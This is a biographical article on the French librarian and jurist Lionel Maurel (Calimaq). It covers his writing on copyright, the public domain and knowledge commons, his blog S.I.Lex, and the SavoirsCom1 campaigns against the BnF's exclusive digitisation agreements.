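# Lionel Maurel (Calimaq): librarian, jurist, commons advocate and CNRS official

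## Legal training and work in libraries

Lionel Maurel (born 1976) is a French library curator and jurist who writes about copyright, digital libraries and the commons, mostly under the pen name Calimaq. He studied public law before he became a librarian. He worked first at the French national library (Bibliothèque nationale de France, BnF), later in university libraries, and then at the CNRS, the national research organisation. He was deputy scientific director of one of the CNRS's institutes in November 2021, according to a profile in Ouvrir la Science's *Archives des Actors*.

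For a long time French librarians took little interest in copyright and had little need to, since hardly anyone objected when they lent protected books or let readers photocopy them. Then 298 writers, backed by authors' societies and the publishers' association, threatened in February 2000 to forbid libraries to lend their books. Parliament ended the dispute in 2003 with a statutory licence, under which the law permits lending and rightholders share a set payment. Maurel recalls in his first book, *Bibliothèques numériques* (2008), that the dispute left deep marks because lending had seemed inseparable from the idea of a library. Copyright became an issue again with the "Dadvsi" law of 1 August 2006, which brought a European directive on copyright in the information society into French law. Maurel was training as a library curator that year.

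### Copyright, the public domain and the commons

Copyright gives an author economic and moral rights. The economic rights are exclusive, so nobody else may copy the work or communicate it to the public without permission. The author can transfer these rights to a publisher by contract, and in France they generally last until seventy years after the author's death. Moral rights, such as the right to be named, never expire in France. French law has a closed list of exceptions, which are uses allowed without permission, and French judges read it narrowly. Maurel gives the example of quotation. A critic may quote a short passage of a text, but the courts have applied the same rule to pictures, so a critic may reproduce only part of a painting, which makes the painting hard to discuss.

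Once the economic rights run out, a work enters the public domain, and anyone may copy, adapt or sell it. Maurel thought people could make little use of this freedom until works were digitised, because old books are expensive and heritage libraries do not readily open their reserves to ordinary readers.

A commons is a resource that a community shares under rules it sets itself, such as a village pasture or a free encyclopedia. Enclosure originally meant fencing off shared land. In their preface to *S.I.Lex, le blog revisité*, a 2019 collection on Maurel's writing edited by Leroy-Terquem and Clément, Sylvia Fredriksson and Nicolas Sauret extend the word to restrictions on the right to use knowledge. A library encloses knowledge in this sense when it scans an eighteenth-century atlas and forbids readers to reuse the images, even though no one holds copyright in the atlas. Maurel was already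 objecting to this practice in 2008, and he asked French libraries to give up all such restrictions, including those on commercial reuse.

With an open licence, an author gives everyone permission in advance. The best-known family is Creative Commons, which began at Stanford in 2001 around the lawyer Lawrence Lessig. All its ordinary licences allow copying and distribution. The author can also require users to credit the author, leave the work unaltered, avoid commercial use, or release any adaptation on the same terms. The permitted combinations make six licences. The author still owns the copyright and uses it to give these permissions. An author who applies the CC0 tool instead gives up rights so that the work is as free as one in the public domain. CC0 was only just appearing in 2008, and Maurel recommended it to libraries as a label for scans of old works.

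### From public law to Enssib

Maurel holds a DEA, a former French postgraduate degree, in fundamental public law. According to the author note in Maurel (2007), an article on Creative Commons in libraries, he had also been a *moniteur*, a junior university teacher, at the social sciences university in Toulouse. The note gives no dates for the degree or the teaching post.

He then entered Enssib, the national school near Lyon that trains library curators, in the class of 2006–2007. Library curators (*conservateurs des bibliothèques*) are senior French civil servants who run libraries and decide what to acquire, preserve and, increasingly, digitise. According to Leroy-Terquem and Clément, his class was the first at the school to open a group blog.

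Maurel did the decisive part of his training in Montreal, on a placement at Bibliothèque et Archives nationales du Québec (BAnQ), the national library of Quebec. He worked in its legal and digitisation departments from September to November 2006, weeks after the Dadvsi law, which had left him discouraged. Librarians had lobbied hard and won copyright exceptions, including for preservation copies and disabled readers, but Parliament had drafted them narrowly and had given legal protection to the digital locks that publishers put on files. He compared the result to a Pyrrhic victory. In Montreal, he found that BAnQ asked rightholders for permission rather than waiting for exceptions.

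Maurel submitted a dissertation on the comparison in January 2007. His supervisor was Yves Alix, a senior curator. By Maurel's account, Alix's earlier work on copyright and libraries had drawn him to the subject. Enssib's press offered to publish the dissertation, and Maurel reworked it into a 356-page book, published in 2008 with a preface by Alix.

### The argument of *Bibliothèques numériques*

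A library needs permission both to scan a copyrighted book, which copies it, and to put the scan online, which communicates it to the public. French libraries had mostly avoided the problem by digitising only public domain works, of which they hold an almost inexhaustible stock. Maurel's thesis is that librarians had come to mistake this choice for a legal necessity.

He supports it with the history of Gallica, the BnF's digital library. The BnF's first digitisation programme, which began in 1992, covered some 80,000 volumes, and by one estimate about 40,000 of them were in copyright or of unknown status. Seventeen publishers had agreed to the scanning, for a fee, as an experiment. But by 1997, when the BnF wanted to put the collection online, the internet had arrived, and publishers refused to allow free worldwide access to their books. In the end, little more than 4,000 of the 40,000 went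 into Gallica, and readers could consult about 3,000 of those only inside the library. The BnF then turned to old books for a decade.

BAnQ, by contrast, had included protected works since 1996, and by 2008 it was spending more on acquiring rights than on scanning. Maurel infers that digitising protected works depends more on policy than on law or money. The comparison has an obvious weakness, which he partly concedes. Quebec had seven and a half million inhabitants and a national library dating only from 1968, and it was already well on the way to scanning all its public-domain holdings. It turned to protected works partly because it was running short of public-domain ones, and France was not in that position. Maurel answers that French libraries that rely on their old stock will lose touch with the public and lend support to the idea that modern books can only be put online by breaking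 the rules, as he thought Google was doing.

Maurel replaces the two legal categories, protected and free, with four coloured zones. White is the public domain. Red covers the relatively few protected works that still sell. Green covers works under open licences. The grey zone, a term he takes from a 2005 government report by François Stasse, covers works that are still under copyright but no longer sold. It includes most works published in the twentieth century. He cites the British Library's estimate that only 2% of works are still in active commercial use fifty years after their creation.

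### A book out of print but still in copyright

An invented case shows how the obstacles combine. A novel published in 1955 has been out of print since its only printing sold out. The author died in 1980, so copyright lasts until the end of 2050. A library owns a copy and wants to put it online.

The preservation exception does not cover putting the book online, so the librarian writes to the publisher. But publishing contracts began to mention digital use only in the late 1990s, and French courts hold that an author keeps every right not expressly transferred, as the Versailles appeal court ruled in 1992. The publisher of 1955 therefore probably cannot give permission on its own, and the librarian must find the heirs. If the search fails, the novel becomes an "orphan work", which nobody may use because no one can authorise it, even though the book earns no one any money.

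Maurel considered several solutions. Stasse had proposed that large libraries digitise grey-zone books in return for a flat payment, on the model of the statutory licence for photocopying. Maurel liked the idea and regretted that librarians had received it coolly, but he understood why it failed. A book could enter the zone only if its publisher signed a contract, so librarians still needed the publisher's agreement, and the book could leave the zone again if sales resumed.

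In 2007 the BnF commissioned another report, from Denis Zwirn, who ran an e-book company, on how publishers could take part in Europeana, the planned European digital library. Zwirn calculated that paying publishers for free access to all copyrighted books would cost close to the annual value of the whole French book market. He recommended that Europeana index publishers' e-books and send readers to commercial sites to pay for them. The BnF adopted this model for Gallica, its own digital library, and began testing it in March 2008. Maurel, by then on the BnF's staff, praised the scheme for respecting the law but criticised the calculation behind it, because Zwirn had priced every copyrighted book as though it were still selling. He expected publishers to digitise their recent titles but not older ones, such as a novel from 1955. One participating publisher promised about a hundred out-of-print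 books, but Maurel estimated that millions were needed.

Google scanned works first and gave rightholders a period to object, after which it treated their silence as consent. Maurel rejected this approach for France, where copying requires prior permission, but thought Google had a better chance in the United States under the more flexible doctrine of fair use.

He preferred collective bargaining. BAnQ was drafting an agreement with Quebec's publishers' association under which it would choose out-of-print titles from the lists of willing publishers, pay once for each, and put them online free of charge, starting with poetry. For orphan works, it had negotiated a second agreement with the collecting society Copibec. BAnQ would make a reasonable search for the owners, advertise the titles twice a year in a major newspaper, and deposit a yearly sum from which Copibec could pay any owner who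 came forward. This second agreement would probably have let BAnQ put the novel online. In 2008, though, the two agreements were weak evidence for collective bargaining, because the first was still a draft and the second was awaiting approval from Canada's Copyright Board.

Maurel was wary of asking for new laws. He admired a 2004 Supreme Court of Canada judgment, in a case about photocopiers in a lawyers' library, that treated a copyright exception as a users' right. He would have liked the French constitution to recognise a right of access to culture, but he feared that a campaign for it would set libraries directly against rightholders. He also had little patience at the time with people who invoked the right to culture to defend free file-sharing of the latest releases, because he thought they discredited an argument better kept for the grey zone.

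He found open licences, which need no vote in Parliament, the most promising route. He imagined a national register where authors who cared more about being read than about royalties could sign up their books for digitisation. The register would require authors' explicit consent, whereas Google's method took silence as agreement. The living author of a forgotten monograph might well sign up, but the heirs of the 1955 novelist would first have to hear of the register, so it would help least with the books that are hardest to clear.

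The book ends with ten proposals, including direct approaches to rightholders, a register of public-domain works and collective talks on out-of-print and orphan books. Maurel says that none of them requires a change in legislation. This is true of the eighth only in a narrow sense, since it is a national petition to write access to culture into the constitution.

### The BnF and after

Maurel joined the BnF at the end of his training. A 2007 author note in the *Bulletin des bibliothèques de France*, a journal of the library profession, lists him as scientific coordinator for "Gallica/Pôles associés", the BnF's digital library and network of partner institutions. He has the same title in the notes to Maurel (2009), *Le droit d'auteur dans l'économie de la connaissance*, and Maurel (2011), but the notes do not describe his duties. By 2009 he also sat on the information-law commission of the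 ADBS, the French association of information professionals, and by 2011 he was running the blog S.I.Lex. He also wrote for practitioners, contributing *Numériser son fonds*, a chapter on digitising a collection, to a legal guide on copying.

Maurel's career is less well documented after 2011. These notes do not include the date he left the BnF or the names of the university libraries where he worked next, so the dates and duties of those posts remain unclear. The BnF's publication list on the open archive HAL (HAL-BnF) lists him with Valérie Beaudouin and Philippe Chevallier in the entry for a 2018 volume on the French web of the Great War, which includes a chapter on building a web archive of the subject and opening it to researchers. The entry does not include his employer.

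## The blog S.I.Lex

Maurel opened S.I.Lex on 19 February 2009, some months after his book on digital libraries came out. The book had encouraged him to go on writing, but the law kept changing while he worked on it, and he found it almost painful to approve the proofs because he always wanted to add another judgment or dispute. On a blog he could return to the same subject whenever the law changed. He modelled it more on blogs by information professionals, such as the librarian Silvère Mercier's Bibliobsession, than on those by practising lawyers.

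His pen name, Calimaq, refers to Callimachus, the Greek poet of the third century BC who compiled the first catalogue of the library of Alexandria. Maurel scribbled the name on a scrap of paper while half listening to a class. He then took more than a year to get over what he called his "digital shyness", as he recalls in one of the posts that Leroy-Terquem and Clément reprint. A plan to filter internet access in libraries finally made him start.

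### The Hadopi law and the "white portal"

The plan came up during the debate on the Hadopi bill, which was meant to stop people from sharing copyrighted films and music online. In the text it sent to the Sénat, the government argued that piracy had upset the balance between creators' property and internet users' privacy. The union SUD Culture Solidaires (2009) wanted the bill withdrawn. It expected Hadopi, the public authority that the bill created, to end up regulating the whole web.

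The authority would trace illegal downloads to an internet connection through its IP address and send warnings to the subscriber. If the downloads continued, it could order the access provider to suspend the connection. The first version of the law gave providers between 45 and 60 days to do this, as the deputy Patrick Bloche recalled in the Assemblée nationale (2009). The subscriber was responsible no matter who had used the connection. According to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale, people can fake IP addresses, so subscribers might lose their connection without having shared anything. To address this, the bill would have subscribers install security software.

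Such a law is awkward for a library, which is a single subscriber with hundreds of strangers using its line. The proposed "white portal" would have limited Wi-Fi in public places to a list of approved sites. The National Assembly's cultural affairs committee registered its opinion on the bill, Marland-Militello (2009), *Avis*, on 18 February. Maurel published his first post the next day, declaring in its title that the white portal should make librarians see red. By 13 March he was reporting that the threat seemed to be receding, and the proposal disappeared during the debates.

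The rest of the bill passed, but in June 2009 the Constitutional Council ruled that only a court could cut off someone's internet access. A second law, in October, therefore gave the decision to judges, who could use a simplified criminal procedure. La Quadrature du Net (2009), a digital-rights group that Maurel later worked with, objected that this procedure allowed no hearing before judgment and no judicial inquiry into Hadopi's evidence.

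### Readers and anniversaries

Maurel published his 100th post in January 2010 and his 300th in October 2012, or about one every four days. On 2 March 2017 he announced that he had passed 600 posts and two million page views. He called the occasion the blog's seventh anniversary, although the blog was eight years old. Since 2012 it had drawn 20,000 to 30,000 page views a month. Nearly half the visits went to older posts, but traffic collapsed if he published nothing for two weeks.

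Maurel gives better evidence of the blog's influence than page views, though all of it is his own account. Journalists contacted him after reading posts on Pokémon Go and on the Louvre's Vermeer exhibition, and students wrote to say that the blog had led them to their thesis subjects. A 2013 interview about seed libraries, where readers exchange seeds as well as books, became one of his most-read posts. He thought it had helped the idea to spread, though he said he had not invented it.

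Readers' comments shaped the posts. In August 2009 Maurel wrote about Saint Finnian and what he described as the first plagiarism case in history. The post drew about forty comments, which led him to rewrite whole passages. He estimated that answering them took at least five times as long as writing the post. From about 2015 the comments dwindled as readers moved to Twitter, where he found the discussion less well argued and sometimes reduced to caricature.

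Maurel used the anniversary posts to reflect on his professional identity. After 100 posts he still considered himself a librarian far more than a jurist, though he doubted that S.I.Lex was still only a library blog. By 2012 he was unsure whether he was a librarian, jurist, researcher, journalist or activist, or a mixture of them all. He had thought of giving up library work to write, but concluded that the blog would die if he did, because his approach to the law depended on his being a librarian. He settled on calling himself an "author", meaning someone who lives with writing.

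Le Droit du Serf, an authors' collective, had helped him reach that conclusion. It asked him to join its fight against a bill on out-of-print books. He first wanted to refuse because the collective held a stricter view of authors' rights than he did, but he joined once he saw that both sides wanted the author at the centre of the system. In 2017 he was still complaining about how much work being Calimaq required.

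### Giving up the rights: a post taken apart

On 2 March 2013 Maurel put the whole blog under CC0. He announced this in an interview that shows how he argues, though the interviewer, the novelist Pouhiou, raises most of the objections. In his ordinary posts Maurel had to anticipate objections himself. Leroy-Terquem and Clément describe these posts as tightly reasoned, heavily sourced, humorous enough to keep people reading, and written partly to forestall criticism.

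Like many of Maurel's posts, this one begins with something in the news. The novelist Pouhiou was raising €2,200 to give away at least 32 printed copies of his first novel. He had already released his novels under CC0, partly because of an earlier post on S.I.Lex. Maurel had promised to change the blog's licence if the appeal succeeded, which it did in 22 days.

Before switching to CC0, Maurel had used CC BY, the Creative Commons licence whose only condition is that users credit the author. CC0 drops that condition, but French authors cannot renounce their moral right to be named. Even a ghostwriter who has signed a promise of secrecy can ask a court to recognise their authorship, and Maurel cites the nineteenth-century dispute between Alexandre Dumas and his collaborator Auguste Maquet. CC0 allows for this by waiving rights only as far as the law permits. The waiver is therefore complete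 in the United States, where moral rights barely exist, but not in France, where Maurel thought CC0 should in theory be read as CC BY.

He admitted that the change would have little practical effect and called it symbolic. He wanted to step outside copyright altogether, and open licences still work through it. He also felt that he owed his posts to conversations online and ought to give them back.

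Pouhiou asked Maurel why he had never forbidden commercial use. He replied that he wanted as many readers as possible. The news site OWNI had republished his posts with new titles and illustrations and had translated some into English, which a non-commercial licence would have made much harder. Maurel did not recommend his choice to everyone, and a few months earlier he had defended the non-commercial clause for authors who need to earn money from their work.

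Plagiarism was a more personal worry, since someone had already published one of his texts under another name. He borrowed an answer from the American artist Nina Paley, who holds that communities enforce credit by custom and do not necessarily need the law. This works well for a blogger whose thousands of readers would recognise his text, but custom gives an unknown writer less protection.

They disagreed about the "share-alike" condition, under which adaptations must carry the same licence. Pouhiou thought this compulsion was itself a kind of enclosure. Maurel thought it prevented enclosure by stopping anyone from taking the work back out of common use, and he considered it right for Wikipedia. He had avoided it on S.I.Lex because it can be hard to apply. OWNI, for example, edited his posts and used a different licence for its own site.

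Maurel ends the post by proposing that French law expressly recognise the public domain. He had drafted reforms to do this in October 2012. He argues that campaigners against copyright enforcement are always on the defensive, and that the public domain would let them claim positive rights over culture. He also hopes it could protect human genes and seeds from patents, but he only sketches this claim, which is much larger than the one about his blog.

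### A book made by readers

At least five publishers had offered to turn S.I.Lex into a book, but every attempt had failed. The posts needed rewriting to make sense outside their original context, and Maurel would not stop blogging long enough to do it. In late 2017 Enssib's press proposed making the book without him, with an editorial team asking other people to choose and introduce posts.

The team first commissioned chapters from specialists. In February 2018 Maurel published its call for contributions on the blog, inviting readers to write about posts that had changed, intrigued or annoyed them. Bernard Majour, a librarian who had commented for years, congratulated him under the post. Maurel encouraged him to take part, and Majour wrote a chapter. *S.I.Lex, le blog revisité* came out in December 2019 as a free e-book of 685 pages, with fourteen paths through more than 200 posts.

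Maurel told his readers that he would have no say over the book and no copyright or moral rights in it. The claim about moral rights goes further than his 2013 analysis, in which he explained that French authors cannot give them up. CC BY would also have allowed the press to make the book as long as it named him, which it did anyway. CC0 added a clear public signal that he would not interfere.

The press set stricter terms for the book. Its rights page forbids commercial use and modification, except for a chapter on open science that its author, Alexandre Hocquet, insisted on releasing under CC0. However, the cover page of the online edition lists the more permissive CC BY. Maurel's original posts remain free to reuse whichever licence applies to the book.

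### Is it right to speak of "enclosure"?

By 2017 Maurel saw the commons as the theme connecting everything he wrote, and he usually called what threatened them "enclosure". He took the idea from a comparison with English farming. An essay in La Vie des idées (2013), a French online review, dates the start of enclosure to a 1235 statute and its peak to 1765–1785. By 1840 landowners had fenced in most of the open fields and pastures that still covered much of England in 1700. The American jurist James Boyle called the growth of copyright and patents a "second enclosure movement".

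The historian Allan Greer (2014), in *Confusion on the Commons*, shared the alarm about intellectual property but thought the comparison misleading. He pointed out that critics who speak of enclosure equate ideas with land, as advocates of copyright and patents had done before them. In the eighteenth century, those advocates took John Locke's argument that whoever cultivates the soil may own it and applied it to intellectual work.

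Greer also objected that enclosure on this scale was an English experience. Elsewhere the powerful often used common land as a weapon. In sixteenth-century Spain the crown let the Mesta, an association of big livestock owners, graze its herds across village land. Spanish settlers took a version of the system to Mexico, where cattle trampled indigenous people's maize fields. Before the American plains were fenced, ranchers' cattle roamed an "open range" and helped to drive out the bison on which the Plains Indians lived. Greer saw a parallel online, where companies such as Google and Facebook profit by opening things up, and he suggested "counter-enclosure" as a better word for what Google did to authors when it scanned their books.

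The French translation, *Confusion sur les Communs* (Greer, 2015), appeared that March, and Maurel replied in September with *Communs de la connaissance et enclosures*. He argued that the modern idea of the commons owes less to the English village than to Elinor Ostrom, the American political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009. Garrett Hardin had claimed in 1968 that a shared pasture is doomed, because each herder gains by adding another animal while everyone bears the damage. Ostrom studied real fisheries, forests and irrigation systems and found that communities could preserve them by setting rules for use, monitoring one another and punishing abuses. She and Charlotte Hess later extended the approach to knowledge. Maurel therefore treats enclosure as a general concept that covers any appropriation threatening people's right to use a shared resource.

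His three examples are not equally good. The owner of a printed book can lend it, give it away or resell it, but the buyer of an e-book usually gets only a limited licence, often backed by a digital lock. Readers have lost rights they used to have, as the villagers did. Seeds are nearly as close a parallel, since farmers traditionally replanted part of their harvest and the terms on patented varieties forbid it, though farmers may still replant older varieties. Scientific journals are a weaker example. Universities pay for both the researchers and access to their articles, but publishers also sold journals by subscription in the age of print, so it is hard to say when the articles were a commons that someone later enclosed.

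Maurel replied that the colonial cases Greer described were not commons. The colonisers had let anyone use resources that indigenous custom had once regulated, and Maurel called this a tragedy of the commons organised by force. That description fits the bison, which anyone could shoot, but it fits the Mesta badly, which had members, privileges and royal regulations. The Mesta was a commons that served stock-owners and was disastrous for everyone else. Maurel's reply does not refute Greer's warning that a commons can be unjust to outsiders, and Maurel said that activists should take this history seriously.

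His argument about the internet companies was stronger. Facebook's users have no part in governing it, so by Ostrom's standards it is not a commons, however open it looks. Google had sought a settlement with publishers that would have given it exclusive rights over out-of-print books, but an American court refused to approve it. Judges later allowed the scanning to continue as fair use, provided Google did not sell the books, and gave libraries similar freedom. Maurel's account shows that Google wanted exclusivity as well as openness, but he does not answer the authors whose books Google had scanned without asking, a practice he had himself rejected for France in 2008.

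He did not answer the point about Locke. He also claimed that anyone who gives up the word "enclosure" should logically stop talking about knowledge commons. That does not follow, because one can defend Wikipedia as a commons and call the threat to it privatisation. His reply shows that "enclosure" can describe real losses of rights over information, but not that the word is indispensable.

### Non-humans, and the blog since 2019

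In its later years the blog moved beyond information. In *Ramener le droit sur Terre*, their preface to the readers' book, Fredriksson and Sauret (2019) report that Maurel had recently extended his thinking to non-humans and was drawing on the rights of nature, the idea that a river or a forest can hold legal rights. This changes the theory considerably, because a river with rights has interests that the community must respect and somebody must represent, whereas in Ostrom's work the community manages the river or forest as a resource. Fredriksson and Sauret admire the move but do not explain what rules Maurel would adopt.

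In 2019, Leroy-Terquem and Clément put the blog's total at nearly 700 posts. In his call to readers the year before, Maurel had promised to keep publishing as long as he had the strength. It is unclear how often he has posted since 2019 or whether he has written about AI on the blog.

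## Campaigns with SavoirsCom1 and La Quadrature du Net

In September 2012, Maurel and Silvère Mercier, the librarian behind the blog Bibliobsession, launched SavoirsCom1, a collective that campaigns for knowledge commons. Maurel had by then been writing S.I.Lex for three and a half years. The year before the launch, he and Mercier had published *Vers les « communs de la connaissance »* with five co-authors (Le Crosnier, Ertzscheid et al., 2011). The article described knowledge commons as neither public nor private and argued that people can organise the exchange of knowledge outside the limits of ownership.

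Both founders of SavoirsCom1 already had readers. In 2012 several other library bloggers closed their blogs and moved to Twitter, but Maurel's posts grew longer. He was struck by how tense the French copyright debate had become. Leroy-Terquem and Clément give this as the reason for founding SavoirsCom1, which they say brought together a community that had already begun to form.

The fullest account of the collective's early days is Tisserant (2014), *Domaine public et biens communs de la connaissance*, a dissertation by a trainee curator at Enssib, where Maurel had also studied. Clément Tisserant interviewed twenty people, including Maurel and Mercier. Nine were members of SavoirsCom1, and another nine were library professionals outside it, one of them a former member. He quotes them anonymously, so readers can seldom tell which remarks are Maurel's. Tisserant's supervisor worked at the BnF,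 whose contracts the collective was attacking, but Tisserant released the dissertation under CC0, so it is hard to place him on either side.

Tisserant traces the collective largely to a disagreement with the librarians' professional associations, which its founders considered slow and politically timid. SavoirsCom1 explained on its website that persuading existing organisations to take up new issues took too much energy. Maurel and Mercier did not mention this disagreement in their interviews, but one of them said the outlook of the IABD, the joint body of the French archive, library and documentation associations, had always seemed rather narrow to him. He wanted to support causes that concerned more than libraries.

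SavoirsCom1 had no legal status as an association. New members needed an existing member to sponsor them. In theory, members took turns running the site and everyone approved a text before it went online. Several librarians outside the collective told Tisserant that the founders had too much control over it. He could not determine whether they were right, because most posts carried only the collective's logo. Of the 29 members who gave their occupation, 14 worked in libraries, yet the word "library" appears only twice in the manifesto.

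### The manifesto

The collective started from a very broad definition of the commons, which Nonolapéro (2012) quoted in *Naissance du collectif SavoirsCom1* when announcing the launch on LinuxFr, a free-software news site. It covers natural resources such as forests, material ones such as machine tools, and immaterial ones such as knowledge. It also includes the forms of governance that let people share and protect them, as Ostrom's work would require.

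The manifesto deals mainly with digital policy. Its first demand is net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. SavoirsCom1 also wanted guarantees for personal data, open access to research and to public-domain works, the release of public data, freedom to share works non-commercially, and an end to digital locks.

The demand for non-commercial sharing marks a change in Maurel's position, since in 2008 he had little patience with people who defended the free sharing of new releases. But the collective did not want to abolish copyright. Tisserant points out that its members commonly used Creative Commons licences, which depend on copyright.

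### The BnF's agreements with private firms

The collective's best-known campaign was against the BnF, Maurel's former employer. In July 2011 the library invited private companies to help digitise its collections, with backing from a state investment programme. In October 2012, well before any contract was signed, the deputy Rogemont objected in *Question écrite n° 7527* that the BnF's digitised collections had so far been free for everyone to consult on Gallica, and that the library was now going back on this principle even for works in the public domain.

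The culture ministry announced two agreements on 15 January 2013. Under the first, ProQuest would digitise 70,000 books printed between 1470 and 1700. Under the second, Believe Digital and Memnon Archiving Services would digitise more than 200,000 sound recordings, only some of which were in the public domain. As the deputy Guégot pointed out in *Question écrite n° 18120*, the firms obtained exclusive rights to exploit the files for ten years. According to another deputy, Grandguillaume, in *Question écrite n° 30493*, they would sell the collections as databases, and the files would go onto Gallica only afterwards. However, 3,500 of the books, or one in twenty, would go online at once, according to IABD's *Domaine public* (2013). Readers without access to the database would have to go to the BnF to consult the other 66,500.

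Within three days, on 18 January, SavoirsCom1 issued a joint statement with La Quadrature du Net, the free-software association Framasoft, the French branch of the Open Knowledge Foundation and COMMUNIA, a European network that defends the public domain (De Filippi, 2013, *Privatization of the public domain by the BnF*). *Campaigns against the privatization of digitized public domain material in France*, one campaigner's account, adds a sixth signatory, Regards Citoyens. The groups wanted the ministry to publish the agreements and cancel them. By the next morning, Gay had shared La Quadrature's text with LinuxFr readers (Gay, 2013, *Non à la privatisation du domaine public par la Bibliothèque nationale*).

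The collective accused the BnF of "copyfraud", a term that an American jurist coined in 2006 for a false claim to copyright. The term fits the agreements only loosely. Anyone may reprint a book from 1600, and Tisserant notes that the exclusivity did not seem to stop other publishers from bringing out the same texts. The BnF restricted only access to its scans. When a book is rare, though, the practical effect may be much the same, because a publisher needs a copy to work from.

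The BnF's president, Bruno Racine, replied in *Le Monde* that the agreements would greatly speed up digitisation. The exclusivity was meant to make the work profitable for the companies. If the BnF could not otherwise have scanned the books within ten years, readers lost little by waiting and gained the scans at the end. If public money could have paid for the work sooner, the agreements delayed free access for the sake of a private database. Outsiders could not easily judge which was the case while the contracts were secret, so the demand to publish them was better justified than the demand to cancel them.

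The professional associations that Maurel and Mercier had found timid took much the same position. On 21 January the IABD declared that no exclusivity, in law or in fact, should apply to works in the public domain. Three days later ADBU, the association of university library directors, called the secrecy unacceptable in *La numérisation des œuvres du domaine public doit permettre leur libre accès* (2013) and said it was reminiscent of the agreement between Google and the municipal library of Lyon.

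Maurel made the argument in the national newspaper *Libération* on 26 January, in an article written with three co-authors. On 10 April, the National Assembly's cultural affairs committee heard Maurel and Mercier, and then Racine, at the same sitting (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 37*, 2013). Tisserant found it remarkable that librarians obtained this kind of national hearing.

The campaign was at best a partial success. By 22 April SavoirsCom1 was protesting blacked-out passages in the published agreements. The ten-year exclusivity remained in place. Grandguillaume was still questioning the minister about it in June, and Tisserant described it as in force in January 2014.

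### Commercial use without exclusivity

SavoirsCom1 did not object to companies making money from old documents. In another dispute of the same period, the genealogy company Notrefamille.com was in litigation from 2010 with several public archive services that refused to hand over their digitised records free of charge. Maurel supported the company several times on S.I.Lex, and SavoirsCom1 called for archives to open their data.

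The two positions are consistent with each other and with what Maurel had asked of libraries in 2008. A company that copies an archive's records leaves everyone else free to copy them too, whereas the BnF had promised to withhold its scans from other users for ten years.

The archives case is still awkward for a defender of the commons. The head of a departmental archive that had fought the company told Tisserant that many local people were scandalised that a private firm was taking and selling the memory of their ancestors, which they regarded as a common good. A community that wants to set rules for the use of its own records is close to what Ostrom described.

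The courts disagreed but generally let the archives keep some control. A court in Poitiers relied on database producers' rights, and an appeal court in Lyon on the protection of personal data. The Lyon decision exposes a tension in the manifesto, which calls for both open public data and guarantees on personal data, because records about named people can make it impossible to have both in full.

### A law to protect the public domain

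French law mentions the public domain but does not define it. Jurists usually describe it as what remains once copyright expires, which leaves room for other claims. A library that scans an old book may invoke its rights over the database that holds the scan. It could also rely on a 1978 law that let cultural institutions set their own conditions for reusing public information. On 27 October 2012 Maurel published a draft law on S.I.Lex to close these gaps, and SavoirsCom1 endorsed it four days later.

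Maurel and Mercier had already spoken to the Lescure mission, which was advising the government on cultural policy in the digital age. In May 2013 the mission recommended that the law define the public domain and state that a faithful reproduction of a public-domain work is also in the public domain. On 31 October SavoirsCom1 helped run a study day on the subject at the National Assembly. A week later the deputy Isabelle Attard introduced a bill, which every member of the ecologist group signed.

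Attard's bill and Maurel's draft were broadly the same. Nobody would be allowed to restore a monopoly over a public-domain work by other legal means, and anyone who tried would face penalties, as copyright infringers do. Authors could place their own works in the public domain, which would also include works that public employees produced as part of their jobs.

The reform would also have removed the extra years of copyright that French law adds for the two world wars. These extensions, together with a further thirty years for authors who "died for France", kept the work of the poet Guillaume Apollinaire, who died in 1918, under copyright until September 2013. Maurel and two co-authors marked the expiry in *Libération*.

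Maurel and Attard also wanted a public register of public domain works, which Maurel had already proposed in 2008. Tisserant saw a risk that a register would suggest a work is protected until someone lists it, contrary to the campaigners' view that the public domain is the rule and copyright the exception. Such a list would still be very helpful to a librarian who has to decide whether a book is free to use.

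The collective asked for a law on the public domain rather than the commons, for a reason that not all its members shared. Some told Tisserant that public-domain works are commons by definition, since they belong to everybody. Others followed Ostrom and held that a work becomes part of a commons only when a community takes charge of it and sets rules. Two of them gave the example of an American who copied some 3,000 images from the website of the National Portrait Gallery in London to Wikimedia Commons, the Wikipedia movement's image bank. The museum threatened to sue, then gave up. On this second view, Parliament can keep the images free for anyone to use but cannot create the community that looks after them.

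In November 2013 the culture minister, Aurélie Filippetti, said she too wanted to recognise the public domain, and her planned bill on artistic creation seemed a possible place to do so. Attard's bill never became law. A later attempt to protect the public domain through the 2016 Digital Republic law also failed.

### Objections from other librarians

In his abstract, Tisserant describes the sharing of digital files as central to the collective's programme and to the controversy it caused among librarians. But most of the objections he records are about other things, mainly the collective's right to be heard and the people it served.

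Some librarians regretted that officials and journalists sometimes gave SavoirsCom1 at least as much attention as they gave the professional associations, although it represented only its members. Several added that certain members lacked the career background or training to speak on these subjects. Tisserant finds this unconvincing because the collective never claimed to speak for librarians. Another critic accused it of a "totalitarian" discourse that punished dissent, which is hard to believe because its members could not agree on what a commons was.

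A more serious objection concerned the general interest, which French public servants traditionally see themselves as serving. One curator felt bound to the general interest rather than to the interests of communities. Another said that SavoirsCom1 thought only of internet users. Tisserant considers the second criticism partly fair, since much of what the collective defended did not yet concern the whole population. Several members replied that they were also acting in the general interest, but trusted the state less to protect it. They had some reason for this distrust, because a public library and a ministry had signed the BnF agreements.

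File sharing poses a particular problem for libraries, because people borrow partly to avoid buying. If they could lawfully exchange any digital work for free, libraries would lose part of their role as suppliers, and Tisserant concludes that librarians who support such sharing should rethink what libraries are for. He also connects the controversy to the question of how to pay for creation, but hardly develops the point. His dissertation is therefore weak evidence of what librarians thought about file sharing itself.

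The members he interviewed were not very worried about the loss of this role. One said that libraries were only a tool of public policy, and that it was dangerous to start from the need to defend them. Another expected libraries' physical collections to shrink and their buildings to become more like workshops, with shared equipment such as 3D printers.

Some members also tried to change people's view of copying by helping to organise "copy parties", where visitors could copy works from a library's collections. The parties reached Paris in October 2013. Since December 2011 French law had allowed private copying only from a lawful source, and a library's own collection seemed to meet that condition. Copy parties were much more modest than the sharing that the manifesto calls for, because a reader who copies a library's disc for private use does not make it available to strangers online.

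Activism could also be difficult to combine with a public post. One member told Tisserant that they always pushed at work for the public domain to be protected and widely distributed, sometimes successfully, but had to keep their most active campaigning outside the job. They described the situation as a little "schizo" at times. Tisserant does not identify the member, but Maurel was certainly exposed to the same difficulty, as a civil servant who had worked on Gallica until at least 2011 and was criticising the BnF in Parliament two years later.

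### La Quadrature du Net

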